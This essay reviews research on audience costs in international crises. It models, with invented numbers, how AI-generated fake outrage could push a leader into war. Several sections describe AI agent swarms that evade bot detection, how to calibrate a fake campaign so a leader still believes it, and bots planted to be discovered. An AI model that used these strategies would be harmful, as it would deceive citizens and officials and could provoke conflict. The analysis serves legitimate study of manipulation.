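# Synthetic public pressure and leaders' room to back down in international crises

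## What is an audience cost, and how could fake opinion create one?

An audience cost is the political penalty a leader suffers at home for making a threat in an international crisis and then failing to carry it out. Political scientists count only what the leader loses beyond what he or she would have lost by never making the threat. Voters may impose the penalty, but so may rival ministers, opposition politicians and party committees. A leader who expects a heavy penalty may press on towards a war that seemed not worth fighting when the crisis began.

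Leaders learn what these audiences think partly from sources that outsiders can tamper with, such as social media, messages to officials and press coverage of both. Programs that write like people can now fill those sources with opinions that nobody holds. Could such opinions make a leader afraid to back down, or create a real audience cost for doing so? Answering this requires research on both crisis bargaining and online manipulation, which have developed mostly separately.

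### How a crisis runs

*The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz 2009) describes a crisis as a sequence of decisions. One leader wants something that another leader controls, such as territory or a change of policy, and decides whether to issue a challenge, often an ultimatum. If challenged, the second leader concedes or resists. If the second leader resists, the first must either stand firm, which means war, or back down, which leaves the threat unfulfilled.

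Both leaders' earlier choices depend on what they expect to happen at that last step. If the challenger would rather fight than face the reaction at home, the threat is credible, and an opponent who does not think the prize worth a war will give way. If the challenger would rather accept the humiliation, the threat is a bluff, and an opponent who sees this will resist. Only a leader who retreats faces the domestic reaction, but the expectation of it also shapes crises in which nobody retreats.

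This also makes the penalty hard to observe. Leaders who foresee a severe penalty avoid it, so the historical record holds few cases of a leader suffering one in full. Survey experiments can get around this problem. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) reported the first direct evidence from such experiments that citizens rate a leader lower for making an empty threat.

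### Fearon's argument

The modern theory starts from the problem that a government that would fight and one that would not can issue the same warning, so the warning alone gives no reason to believe either. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, answered that crises happen in public, in front of people who can punish a retreat. He modelled a crisis as a war of attrition, a contest of endurance in which each leader repeatedly chooses whether to escalate, attack or back down. Backing down brings audience costs, which grow the longer the two sides have faced each other in public, so retreating after weeks of speeches and troop movements does a leader more harm than retreating on the first day.

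*The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) describes two ways audience costs affect bargaining. First, public threats work as signals, because a leader reluctant to fight would hesitate to risk the political penalty for backing down. Second, threats can change the leader's own incentives. A leader who did not care enough about the dispute to fight over it may become willing to fight after staking their reputation on it. Fearon calls this "lock in". When one side has locked itself in and the other can see it, the other side gives way. When both do so before either has learned how determined its opponent is, the audience costs themselves can lead them to war.

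Fearon's later article, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), distinguishes this kind of signal from a more familiar one. A government that mobilises troops sinks a cost, because it has spent the money whatever happens next. A leader who makes a public threat ties his or her own hands, and incurs an audience cost only if the threat goes unfulfilled. Fabricated opinion can't change what a government has already spent on mobilisation, but the force of a public threat depends on a forecast of how people at home will react, and false information can corrupt that forecast.

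In the 1994 model, publicly known facts about military strength and about how much each side cares have no direct effect once a crisis is under way, because leaders took them into account when they decided to enter it. From then on, the outcome depends on which side's leader would face the higher audience cost for retreating. Fearon expected this cost to be higher in democracies, so he expected democracies to back down less and to signal their intentions more clearly. The usual reasoning is that citizens can remove a leader more easily at an election than by a coup.

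Politicians are less sure about this. When Tomz and three students asked British members of parliament in 2006 which kind of leader was more likely to lose power after backing down, 46 percent named the democrat, 32 percent the dictator, and 22 percent saw no difference. Those who named the dictator said that a dictator has nobody to share the blame with, depends on looking strong, and may be killed after losing office. Fake nationalist anger could therefore worry an authoritarian government as well as an elected one.

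Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that the theory also requires a free press, because citizens cannot punish a failure they have no reliable way of hearing about. Leaders likewise need a fairly accurate picture of public opinion to judge the audience cost of backing down correctly.

### Broken promises, hawkish publics and leaders' guesses

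A prime minister might warn a neighbouring state to leave a disputed island, then do nothing when the neighbour stays. If public approval of the prime minister then falls by ten points, not all of that drop is an audience cost.

Some of the loss comes from people who object that the prime minister's word could not be trusted, which is the inconsistency cost. Some may come from people who disliked the threat of force in the first place, which is the belligerence cost. Both are part of the audience cost because neither would have arisen if the prime minister had made no threat. But many citizens wanted the island back and would have been just as angry at a prime minister who had never threatened force. Their anger is hawkish pressure, which is a demand for a harder line whether or not the leader has made a threat.

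Snyder and Borghard think that hawkish pressure explains most of what other scholars attribute to audience costs. They examined crises since 1945 and found hardly any in which the penalty for a broken threat played a significant part by itself. Leaders mostly avoided threats clear enough to trap them, preferring to warn of unspecified "grave consequences". Publics cared more about what a policy achieved than about whether it matched earlier words, and they cared about national honour with or without an explicit threat. Snyder and Borghard quote the strategist Thomas Schelling on the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. He observed that anyone who declines a public invitation to play has already played. In the few cases where audience costs appeared, the public was already hawkish and had usually pushed the leader into making the threat.

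Their criticism weakens Fearon's theory considerably, but it is less reassuring about fabricated opinion. If they are right, a fake campaign about a leader's broken promise would have little public anger to exploit. A fake campaign that imitates public demands for the return of territory would draw on a stronger source of pressure, and it could start before the leader had threatened anyone.

The perceived audience cost is the penalty the leader expects, which can differ from the penalty the public would impose. Tomz asked 47 British members of parliament how they thought voters would react to a prime minister's handling of a crisis. Of those who read about a prime minister who threatened an invading country and then did nothing, 59 percent expected most voters to disapprove, compared with 15 percent of those who read about a prime minister who stayed out. With so few people, the size of the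 gap is very uncertain (anywhere from 19 to 66 points), though its direction is clear. In a real crisis, these politicians would have had to act on their expectations before any voter had passed judgement.

A leader's room to back down is the set of retreats the leader believes he or she could survive politically. Because it depends on what the leader believes, it can shrink even when public opinion has not changed.

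### Synthetic public pressure

Synthetic public pressure is the appearance of mass opinion produced by fake or automated participants. It is a new form of astroturfing, the practice of disguising an organised campaign as spontaneous support from ordinary people. Astroturfing is one kind of influence operation, which is any organised attempt to shape opinion while hiding who is behind it. An influence operation can also work without simulating a crowd, for example through a forged video of a general. *Synthetification of public opinion* (Saura García, 2025) uses the similar phrase "synthetic public opinion" more broadly, for a general decline of public debate in the European Union's democracies that includes surveillance and the turning of opinions into data.

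Automated crowds predate today's AI. Kumleben and Woolley (2020), in *Gaming Communication on the Global Stage*, describe a trade in political bots, programs that pose as social media users. Some accounts mixed human and automated posting to start conversations, and others liked and reposted those posts until a fringe idea looked normal. Woolley calls this aim "manufacturing consensus". Buyers could hire networks of bots, so they needed no technical skill. The cheaper bots could not hold a conversation, and platforms can fairly easily spot accounts that paste the same text at the same moment.

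The first effect of generative AI, which produces new text and images on request, is to make influence campaigns cheaper. Earlier campaigns needed people to invent personas and keep writing relevant posts. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) explains how language models cut the cost of both tasks and leave fewer of the foreign-sounding slips that give an operation away. It describes a case from October 2019, when the US state of Idaho asked for public comments on a plan to change Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. A single Harvard medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2, a model that is primitive by present standards, as though they came from ordinary citizens. Volunteers who later read AI-written and human comments could not tell them apart.

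AI also makes a fake crowd more varied and longer-lasting, and lets it reply to real people. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define an AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue a common goal while varying their tone and content. By their definition, the agents also adjust in real time to how people respond, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. An agent might discuss football in a local group for months before mentioning a border dispute, and could then argue with anyone who objects. Because each account writes differently and posts at different times, a swarm may lack the copied text and synchronised timing that exposed older botnets.

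AI makes it easier to supply fake opinion, but that opinion may not reach an audience, or the right one. Schroeder and colleagues cite the Twitter campaign that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran around the 2016 US election. One percent of users saw 70 percent of its material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the limits of a human-run operation, which AI could remove. They also say the harms of swarms depend on how platforms rank and moderate posts.

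### Two routes to a leader's decision

Kumleben and Woolley point out that, in crises generally, automated propaganda can both change what the public thinks and distort what decision makers believe the public thinks. These two effects lead to different chains of events when a leader is considering a retreat.

In the first, the fake opinion misleads the leader while the real public stays unmoved. Every one of these links has to hold:

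1. Someone fabricates demands for a hard line, in volume, within the days or hours that the crisis allows.
2. The demands escape removal and reach the leader, through a personal phone, a staff summary, a news report or a poll spoiled by synthetic respondents (AI programs that answer surveys while posing as people).
3. The leader or the leader's advisers take them for the views of real people, and of enough people to matter.
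4. The leader's estimate of the penalty for backing down goes up.
5. The higher estimate tips the decision, so that a leader who would have retreated holds on or escalates.

The second route runs through real people, who end up imposing a real cost:

1. Someone fabricates the demands, as before.
2. They reach citizens, journalists or politicians in meaningful numbers.
3. Some of these people harden their views, or fall silent because they think themselves outnumbered, or report the supposed outrage as news, or adopt the cause for their own advantage.
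4. The change lasts, and spreads among people with the power to punish: swing voters, coalition partners, party rivals.
5. The leader foresees the punishment and gives up a retreat that would otherwise have been acceptable.

The first route is more fragile, because a sound opinion poll or a party manager with good contacts in the constituencies could break it at the third link. Kumleben and Woolley see the danger in leaders who lack such checks or distrust them. In December 2016 a fake news site invented an Israeli threat against Pakistan, and Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter without checking it, reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. In the 2017 British election, according to a former Labour Party director of communications, party officials spent about £5,000 on advertisements aimed at their own leader, Jeremy Corbyn, and his aides, so that he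 would think the campaign was following his instructions. Neither deception involved a fake public demanding war, but they show that false material can reach a senior politician directly and cheaply.

Exposing fake posts helps less on the second route. A government may prove that the first ten thousand angry posts came from machines and still face a revolt by party members who are now angry themselves. The first route can also lead to the second. A leader who mistakes fake opinion for real may try to satisfy it with a public threat, which the real public can then expect the leader to carry out.

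Researchers have studied most of these links separately but have hardly studied the whole chain. Research on crisis bargaining has examined how harshly people judge an empty threat, generally assuming that those people are real. Researchers who study online manipulation have recorded how falsehoods spread and affect ordinary users' beliefs, but they know much less about what reaches senior government officials. Recent work connecting disinformation to de-escalation is still conjecture. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) hypothesizes that disinformation from smaller and proxy wars erodes the shared information that great powers need to step back from a confrontation. This hypothesis concerns trust between governments and does not address what penalty a leader would face at home for stepping back.

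## When would fake outrage make a leader fight, and who would want that?

Suppose the prime minister who told a neighbour to leave a disputed island has reached the last step of the crisis, and the neighbour has stayed. She must either send troops or let the threat lapse, and her phone is full of messages calling retreat a betrayal. Whether these messages can push her into war depends on how close the decision already was, how much she trusts them, and what the neighbour expects her to do. A small model helps to separate these factors. All its numbers are invented for illustration and don't estimate real-world values.

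### Weighing a retreat against a war

Let V be the island's value to the prime minister, p her chance of winning a war for it, and c the harm the war would do her, win or lose. On average, fighting is worth pV − c to her. Backing down is worth −a, where a is the audience cost. She fights if pV − c is greater than −a and backs down if it is less.

Suppose V = 100, p = 0.5 and c = 60. Victory would bring 100 − 60 = 40 and defeat would bring −60, so the expected payoff from fighting is −10. If the audience cost is 5, the leader backs down because she loses less that way. If it is 15, she fights, although she would have done better never to make the threat.

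An audience cost of this size changes a leader's decision only when the choice is already close. If the cost of war rises to 90, her payoff from fighting is −40, and a penalty of 15 for backing down won't make her fight. If it falls to 40, her payoff is 10, and she would fight even without the penalty. Fake outrage should therefore be most dangerous in disputes that a leader was already half willing to fight over. It could tip her into a ruinous war only if she expected a ruinous penalty for backing down. A politician who thinks mainly about staying in office might expect one. Trager and Vavreck, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, found in survey experiments that backing down from a sufficiently explicit threat can reduce a US president's approval more than fighting a war and failing to win it.

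Hawkish pressure enters the same calculation. If nationalist anger over losing the island adds 6 to the prime minister's loss from retreating, her total loss is 5 + 6 = 11 and she fights, even though the audience cost itself is low. The pressure can also take the form of a reward. In one version of their model, Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* adds a popularity bonus for a leader who answers a provocation aggressively. The paper mentions Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 election partly because he seemed unable to deal with the Iranian hostage crisis. A bonus of 6 for fighting affects the prime minister's decision in the same way as a further penalty of 6 for retreating, so a fabricator could use cheering crowds as well as furious ones.

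### How far should she believe the outrage?

Leaving hawkish pressure aside, suppose the prime minister doesn't know whether the audience cost is 5 or 15. Before seeing any public reaction, she gives the higher figure a 30 percent chance. Her expected cost is 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 5 = 8, which is less than the 10 she would lose by fighting, so she leans towards retreat.

Then she sees loud outrage on social media. She knows from experience that such outrage appears 90 percent of the time when the cost is high and 20 percent of the time when it is low. Out of 100 crises like this one, 30 would have a high cost, and 27 of those would bring outrage. The other 70 would have a low cost, and 14 of those would bring outrage. So the cost is high in 27 of the 41 crises with outrage, or 66 percent. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a belief in light of evidence. Her expected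 cost rises to about 11.6, and she fights.

Next, somebody deploys bots, which raise the chance of outrage in low-cost crises from 20 to 70 percent. For simplicity, the chance in high-cost crises stays at 90 percent. Outrage now appears in 27 high-cost crises and 49 low-cost ones, so only 36 percent of the crises with outrage are high-cost. A prime minister who knows about the bots estimates her expected cost at about 8.6 and retreats, while one who doesn't know still estimates it at 11.6 and fights.

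Knowing about the bots can lead her to make the opposite mistake. In 27 of the 100 crises, the outrage comes from real people, but she discounts it and retreats. She loses 15, when she would have lost 10 by fighting. The table counts both kinds of mistake over 100 crises in which the neighbour has already refused to leave.

| | Fights when retreat would have cost 5 | Retreats and pays 15 | Average result |
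|---|---|---|---|
| No bots | 14 | 3 | −7.35 |
| Bots, and she doesn't know | 49 | 3 | −9.10 |
| Bots, and she knows | 0 | 30 | −8.00 |

A prime minister who never looked at social media would always retreat and would also average −8, which is better than the deceived leader does. The well-informed leader does no better than −8 because the bots have made social media useless to her as a source. She would lose the same amount if she wrongly believed there were bots. With these numbers, outrage stops influencing her once she thinks it would appear in more than about 39 percent of low-cost crises.

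A restrained fabricator can also exploit that threshold. If the bots raise the figure from 20 percent to only 38, slightly more than half of all outrage still occurs when the cost is high. Her expected cost is then just above 10, so she fights even though she knows the crowd may be fake. A campaign large enough to push her expected cost below the threshold would have failed to make her fight.

Denter and Ginzburg (2024), in *Troll Farms*, reach a similar result for elections. In their model, a sender uses a troll farm to post messages that voters cannot tell from genuine ones. Voters know that the troll farm exists and how active it is, but it still sways them. Even when fake messages cost nothing, the sender leaves some genuine information in place, because voters would ignore a source that was entirely fake. Voters also become easier to manipulate when the genuine information is more accurate,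 because they then give more weight to any message that looks genuine. The model cannot show how often leaders would be fooled in a crisis, since it is about voters choosing a government. It does suggest that a fabricator would do best to imitate whichever source a leader has found most reliable, such as letters from constituents.

### What the neighbour expects

The neighbour refused to leave because of what it expected the prime minister to do. Suppose its leader also values the island at 100 and faces the same odds and the same cost of war. Keeping the island without a fight is worth 100 to him, giving it up 0, and war −10. He should give up the island only if he is more than about 91 percent sure that she will fight.

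If her audience cost is 15 and everyone can see it, he is sure she would fight, so he leaves. She gets the island without a war and never incurs the cost. This is why Fearon concluded that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, which they incur even when a threat works. But tying their hands also carries a greater risk of war in Fearon's model, because a leader who cannot retreat has to fight any opponent who will not give way.

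In the next case, the neighbour can't see the audience cost. The prime minister knows it is 15, but the neighbour thinks there is a 70 percent chance that it is 5 and that she will back down. Staying on the island is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−10) = 67 to him, so he stays. She fights, and both lose 10 over an island that he would have given up had he known the cost was 15. The audience cost makes her fight without making her threat believable. The result is the same if he sees the anger in her country but attributes it to bots.

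Fake outrage can cause the same mismatch when the true audience cost is only 5.

| | Neighbour expects her to fight | Neighbour expects her to back down |
|---|---|---|
| She believes the outrage | Neighbour leaves, no war | Neighbour stays, war |
| She knows it is fake | Neighbour leaves, her bluff succeeds | Neighbour stays, she retreats and pays 5 |

The neighbour will leave if he realises that the leader believes the posts, even if he doesn't believe them himself. War comes when he recognises that they are fake and assumes that she has too.

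The two governments may read the same outrage differently. Weeks (2008) argues in *Autocratic Audience Costs* that a threat gains credibility when foreigners can see that people at home have the power to punish the leader. Foreigners can judge this without opinion polls, by looking at whether the leader shares power with a party committee or a junta and whether colleagues have removed earlier leaders. For example, British newspapers reported on the insecurity of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev both before and after the Cuban missile crisis. A government that judges its opponent this way would learn little from a week of online fury, real or fake. The prime minister already knows that her party can remove her, but she wants to know whether it will. She might learn a great deal about that from the outrage, or mistakenly think she had.

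Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, sets a harder test, which is that the foreign government must believe citizens would really carry out the punishment. He thinks rational citizens would do so only if they learned that their leader had pursued a policy they would have rejected with the same information. This is hard to learn, because leaders hide their failures and opposition parties reveal little. In his model, those parties endorse everything in a repressive state and may say anything to win office in a democracy. Citizens therefore have to rely on sources that are not seeking office, chiefly a free press. In one of his numerical illustrations, leaders facing accurate media persist with a bad policy no more than about 5 percent of the time. Under poor media, the figure starts at about 12 percent and rises to 100 percent as the public becomes more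 favourable to the leader.

In Slantchev's account, citizens learn about the leader's policy from the media. The prime minister, in turn, learns about citizens' views from the messages on her phone. Both sources can carry fabricated material, possibly with opposite effects. Fake anger raises the penalty she expects. Fake news about the crisis makes it harder for citizens to find out what she did, which by Slantchev's reasoning should weaken the penalty they would impose. She could therefore end up fearing the public more even though it is less able to hold her to account.

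*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) implies a further danger in habitually dismissing foreign anger as fake. In its model, a defender who may or may not be willing to fight tries to deter a challenger. A large enough audience cost either locks reluctant defenders into their threats or keeps them from making threats at all. A smaller cost leaves room for bluffing, so challengers test some threats and sometimes run into a defender who was not bluffing. This leads to more war than if defenders had signalled with sunk costs.

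If governments came to distrust all online outrage, a leader facing a large audience cost would look to them like one facing a small cost. Opponents would have more reason to test her threat, but she would be no freer to withdraw it. This extends the argument of Sawada and colleagues, who do not discuss fabricated opinion. They also note that there is fairly thin evidence for audience costs large enough to commit a leader to war. If such costs are rare, dangerous misreadings of this kind would be less common.

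### Who gains from a fake crowd?

The neighbour has little reason to fake demands for war, because he gets 100 if the prime minister retreats and −10 if she fights. He would do better to convince her that voters consider the island worthless, or that the country is too divided to sustain a war.

Baliga and Sjöström's theory supports this, but it implies that fabricated doves should help a rival mainly in crises where fear makes leaders yield. They study two countries whose leaders each choose a hawkish or a dovish action, and add an extremist in one country who can only send a public message. In some conflicts, as in the game of chicken, an undecided leader would rather give way if the other side is likely to be aggressive. In these conflicts, a message from a pacifist extremist, which they compare to a peace rally, makes the leader at home more dovish and the foreign leader more hawkish.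 The foreign leader gains, and the leader at home would ban the rally if possible. In conflicts where each side grows more aggressive the more aggression it expects, the pacifist has no influence.

A rival can also profit from fake hawks indirectly, by letting the target discover them. A prime minister who knows that bots are at work retreats in all 100 of the crises counted above, compared with 59 when there are no bots. Crude accounts that call for war and are easily exposed could persuade her to ignore real anger as well. Denter and Ginzburg's sender does something similar, aiming hostile messages at voters who already support its side so that they will give less weight to genuine bad news. Denter and Ginzburg point out that real troll farms have posted on both sides of political arguments, which other researchers have usually attributed to a wish to sow conflict. Planting bots to be discovered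 would be risky in a crisis, because a prime minister who failed to notice them would fight.

Some governments want to be attacked, perhaps because an ally will join only a defensive war or their population will unite only behind one. In the classic example, Otto von Bismarck edited the Ems telegram in 1870, which helped provoke France into declaring war on Prussia. Military strength alone would not give the neighbour this motive. If he expected to win nine times out of ten, war would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 60 = 30 to him, still far less than the 100 he gets if she retreats. He would have to want something from the war itself, such as the destruction of her navy.

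A third party can gain from a war without suffering its harms. Baliga and Sjöström's hawkish extremist, whom they call a provocateur, succeeds in conflicts where aggression by each side makes the other more aggressive. The provocateur knows what kind of leader is in power at home and speaks out only when that leader is a moderate who would have stayed peaceful but would turn hawkish out of fear. The foreign leader infers this from the message and prepares to fight, and the leader at home, expecting that, does the same. Both would have been better off without the provocateur. The provocateur's silence also does harm, because the foreign leader infers from it that he is not facing one of these fearful moderates and is therefore more likely to be facing a committed hawk.

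Baliga and Sjöström's leading example is the December 2001 attack on India's parliament by militants whom they describe as sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency, the ISI. Pakistan had sent troops to the Afghan border after the September 11 attacks and was trying to suppress militant groups at home. When India mobilised after the parliament attack, Pakistan moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. Baliga and Sjöström argue that conflict with India relieves the pressure on such groups.

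Their provocateur acts openly, unlike a bot operator. Everyone knows what he wants, and his message carries weight because he knows something about the leader, whereas a fake crowd carries weight only if people mistake it for the public. The motive is the same, though. In the theory, a provocateur who does not know the leader's mind is more likely to gain when tension is already high. In a calm period he may alarm the foreign government while his own leader stays peaceful, which is the outcome he likes least. A foreign group running bots usually wouldn't know the leader's mind either, which suggests it would be most tempted to act in the later stages of a crisis.

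Hawks inside the prime minister's own country know more and can gain whether she fights or retreats. They get their policy if she fights, while a retreat gives them a grievance to use against her, and a party rival may get her job. Weeks describes removing a leader as a coordination problem, in which nobody wants to act alone. A member of parliament who privately wants the prime minister gone will hold back until enough others seem ready. A fake uprising among party members could create that impression and lead members of parliament to cast real votes against her.

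Finally, the prime minister might fake the outrage herself. If the neighbour believes it, she can tell him that her voters will not let her back down, and win the island with a bluff. Leaders never bluff in Fearon's model of hand-tying, but the audience costs they create there are real. A leader who could fake those costs could look committed without facing a real penalty for backing down.

But the neighbour knows this too. Slantchev discusses anti-Japanese demonstrations in China as a possible attempt to create audience costs. He says that if he had been Japan's prime minister, he would have doubted that Beijing could let them continue, because people who learn to organise a protest may later turn on the government. Bots should be even less convincing. A street protest can tie a government's hands because the government may lose control of it, whereas a leader can turn off her own bots.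 If real citizens take up the cause, she can no longer turn off the pressure and her hands are tied, but a neighbour who has already decided that the crowd is fake may not notice.

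## How heavily do publics punish a leader who backs down?

The prime minister's audience costs of 5 and 15 in the island crisis are fictional. To get realistic figures, political scientists have described a crisis to large samples of people and asked whether they approve of how the leader handled it. In the main American experiments, approval is 11 to 24 percentage points lower for a leader who makes a threat and then drops it than for one who stays out from the start. But such a penalty is hard to find in the records of real crises.

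### Letting chance decide who retreats

Averaging the penalties from real crises would underestimate how heavily publics punish leaders for backing down, because the leaders who do so are mostly those who expected little punishment.

Tomz avoided this problem in 2007 by randomly assigning whether the leader backed down. His American respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the president stayed out, and others that the president threatened to intervene and then did nothing. The invader succeeded in both versions, so people who simply wanted it stopped had equal reason to complain. Random assignment also made the two groups similar, on average, in party loyalty and hawkishness. The difference in approval between the groups is therefore the effect of the empty threat, known as the audience cost. *Backing Out or Backing In* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015),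 which built on Tomz's design, reports that this cost was 16 points in his experiment.

Tomz varied other details, including the invader's motive and form of government, and found an audience cost across a wide range of conditions. It was larger among politically active citizens, who have the most influence on policy. It also grew with escalation, but Trager and Vavreck note that in Tomz's data a show of force added nothing to the audience cost of a verbal threat, which rose only when the president pulled out after fighting had begun. On that evidence, a prime minister who sends warships towards the island but retreats before they open fire would be punished no more than one who only made a speech.

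The wording of the speech matters more. In 2006, Trager and Vavreck ran an experiment with 10,400 Americans, who read that a foreign government had massed troops on a smaller neighbour's border and later invaded. Forty percent approved of a president who said the United States would stay out. Approval was 25 percent when the president said the country would "not tolerate" an invasion and then did nothing, and 16 percent when the president said the US military would protect the smaller country and it did not. Disapproval rose by more than approval fell, from 25 percent for staying out to 61 percent for breaking the explicit threat, because fewer people remained neutral.

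### Retreat compared with war

By the last step of a crisis, a leader can only retreat or fight. Trager and Vavreck therefore also described wars in a second experiment, with 2,500 people in October 2008. US forces drove the invader out after twelve months in one version and failed in another, and more than 4,000 American soldiers died in each. Levy and colleagues, who surveyed 2,226 people in 2014, included a president who carried out the threat, but they did not say how the war went. The table shows the percentage of people who approved of the president in each case.

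| Survey | Stayed out | Threatened, then backed down | Threatened, then fought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, vague threat | 40 | 25 | not included |
| 2006, explicit threat | 40 | 16 | not included |
| 2008, explicit threat | 35 | 24 | 40 (lost), 55 (won) |
| 2014, explicit threat | 51 | 29 | 53 (result not given) |

In 2008, losing a war was 16 percentage points more popular than backing down. The uncertainty ranges do not overlap (33 to 47 percent for the lost war, 17 to 30 percent for the retreat). The public was not in a warlike mood, since support for the wars George W. Bush had started was falling at the time. But respondents learned of the 4,000 deaths in a single sentence, and a year of funerals and bad news might have changed their minds. Trager and Vavreck accept that people may judge a crisis differently when they hear about it in the usual ways.

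The 2014 figures show that staying out of the war was unpopular largely because the president had threatened to fight. Approval was 51 percent among people who read about a president who promised to stay out and did so, and 53 percent among those who read about a president who threatened war and went to war. On average, people hardly preferred one policy to the other, provided the president had announced it beforehand.

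An ordinary opinion poll could easily miss this. Trager and Vavreck point out that even if Americans had preferred peace on the eve of the 1991 Gulf War, they might still have thought less of President George H. W. Bush for keeping the peace by dropping his threat. A leader who wants to use a poll to check whether an angry crowd represents the public would need to ask people how they would rate a retreat, because asking only whether they want a war could be falsely reassuring.

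### How much of the penalty is for breaking one's word?

If people dislike broken promises as such, they should also object when a leader promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. Levy and colleagues tested this by adding a president who did that, which they call "backing in". Approval of this president was 41 percent, 12 points lower than for the president who threatened war and fought (53 percent). Backing out of a threat lowered approval by 22 points. That loss became a gain when the president cited new information, so even in a survey the penalty depends on how the leader explains the retreat.

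Levy and colleagues concluded that consistency matters whether a leader backs out or backs in. Their respondents came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and 86 percent were under 44, compared with 44 percent of American adults. The researchers found similar effects across subgroups by sex and education. Another team repeated the experiment in July and August 2021. Its paper, *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (2022), again found a penalty for backing out, but respondents supported a leader who backed into a war just as much as a consistent one.

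The consistency explanation could still hold if people hear a promise to stay out as a promise to stay out for now, as Levy and colleagues suggest. They also found that people were somewhat readier to assume a president had received new information when the president unexpectedly went to war than when the president unexpectedly held back. Alternatively, much of what looks like anger at leaders for breaking their word may be dislike of weakness. The audience cost would then have much in common with hawkish pressure, but it would still depend on the threat, since a president who openly stayed out was far more popular than one who backed down.

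Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, also argue that the standard experiments may exaggerate how much people care about consistency, because the gap in approval includes the belligerence cost as well as the inconsistency cost. When they separated the two costs in an experiment, the balance between them varied considerably with the kind of people the leader answers to. Hawks tend to worry that inconsistency will damage their country's reputation, while doves worry just as much that belligerence will.

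Once a leader has made a threat, the two parts of the penalty push her in different directions. Suppose that 6 of the 15 points the prime minister expects to lose by retreating come from citizens who hated her threat to use force. They would be at least as angry if she carried it out, so she would lose those 6 points by fighting too. Her payoff from war falls from −10 to −16, which is worse than the −15 from retreating, so she backs down. The audience cost is still 15 points, but it no longer drives her to war. The gap between staying out and backing down can therefore overstate the pressure on a leader to fight, especially if her supporters are doves.

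Some of the gap may have nothing to do with threats or promises. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs* (2019) argues that the scenarios in earlier experiments also make the leader look incompetent. In Trager and Vavreck's version, the invader conquers the neighbour whether or not the president made a threat, but only the president who made one has visibly tried and failed to prevent the conquest. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) adds that people in surveys dislike inconsistent politicians in general, so their answers may reveal little about concern for the nation's standing abroad.

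The reasons people give do not settle why they punish a leader who backs down, because people who have just read about a broken threat may cite it as the obvious reason even if something else caused their disapproval. In Tomz's experiment, 72 percent of respondents attributed their disapproval to the president saying one thing and doing another. The figure was 61 percent after excluding those who thought the president had misread the situation. Levy and colleagues asked separate questions about competence, the country's reputation and whether other governments would believe future American threats and promises. Future credibility explained more of the penalty than competence did.

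Voters could also punish empty threats without caring about consistency. In the mathematical model in *Accountability of Politicians in International Crises and the Nature of Audience Cost*, the citizens' best strategy is always to punish a leader who starts a crisis and then backs down, because this would discourage leaders from starting crises they do not mean to see through. Whether citizens should also punish retreat more than war depends on how acceptable the existing situation is and how much a war would cost. So voters might reasonably punish the prime minister for starting the quarrel over the island and still prefer that she end it by retreating.

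### Does it matter who the leader and the voters are?

Even devoted supporters may punish a leader for backing down from a threat. *Is There a Trump Effect* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf 2019) tested this after Donald Trump had won the 2016 election but before he took office. Its scenario named the leader as Trump, as Barack Obama or only as "The President". Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally for backing down. Trager and Vavreck had also found no party effect on the basic audience cost.

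The timing weakens the result, because nobody had yet seen Trump make and drop a threat as president. Evers and colleagues cite a less reassuring 2017 *Washington Post* article by Sarah Croco and Jared McDonald, which concluded that Trump's supporters did not care that he had ordered an American air strike on Syria after years of opposing such strikes. But this was a case of backing in, which the 2021 replication also found people tolerate. The article leaves open whether the same supporters would have forgiven him for threatening a strike and then calling it off.

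Trager and Vavreck found that a president's party clearly affected how people judged decisions about war. Forty-seven percent approved of a Democratic president who fought and lost, compared with 34 percent for a Republican. Trager and Vavreck suggest that voters learn more when a politician acts out of character. Voters may assume that a Republican who starts a war favors war, but that a Democrat probably had to fight. By the same reasoning, a Democrat who stays out looks weak. Among voters who supported neither party, 65 percent disapproved of a Democratic president who stayed out, compared with 23 percent for a Republican. This comparison rests on just 47 people, so the true gap could be much smaller. The presidents in it had made no threat, so it is evidence about hawkish pressure rather than punishment for backing down. If the pattern holds more widely, a fake campaign calling for war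 would find a more receptive audience when the leader was already seen as a dove.

Leaders outside democracies can also face public disapproval for backing down. *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime* (2020) reports survey experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, in which empty threats drew disapproval of the Chinese government. Citizens of a one-party state may be reluctant to criticise it in a survey, so their answers could understate their disapproval. Public anger over a retreat is therefore plausible in China, but citizens have no election in which to act on it, and the survey cannot show how much an official would lose because of it.

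### Why real crises provide so few examples

Participants in an experiment have just read about the threat, but in a real crisis people have to hear about it, remember it and care about it more than about the price of food. Potter and Baum studied 35 years of military disputes and concluded that voters need both a strong opposition and widely available media to learn of foreign policy blunders.

Snyder and Borghard say the most convincing example would be a public that opposed military action but still punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat to use force. They could not find a clear case. They looked most closely at the crises that seemed most favourable to the theory, including the Suez crisis of 1956, in which Britain and France gave Egypt an unusually plain ultimatum.

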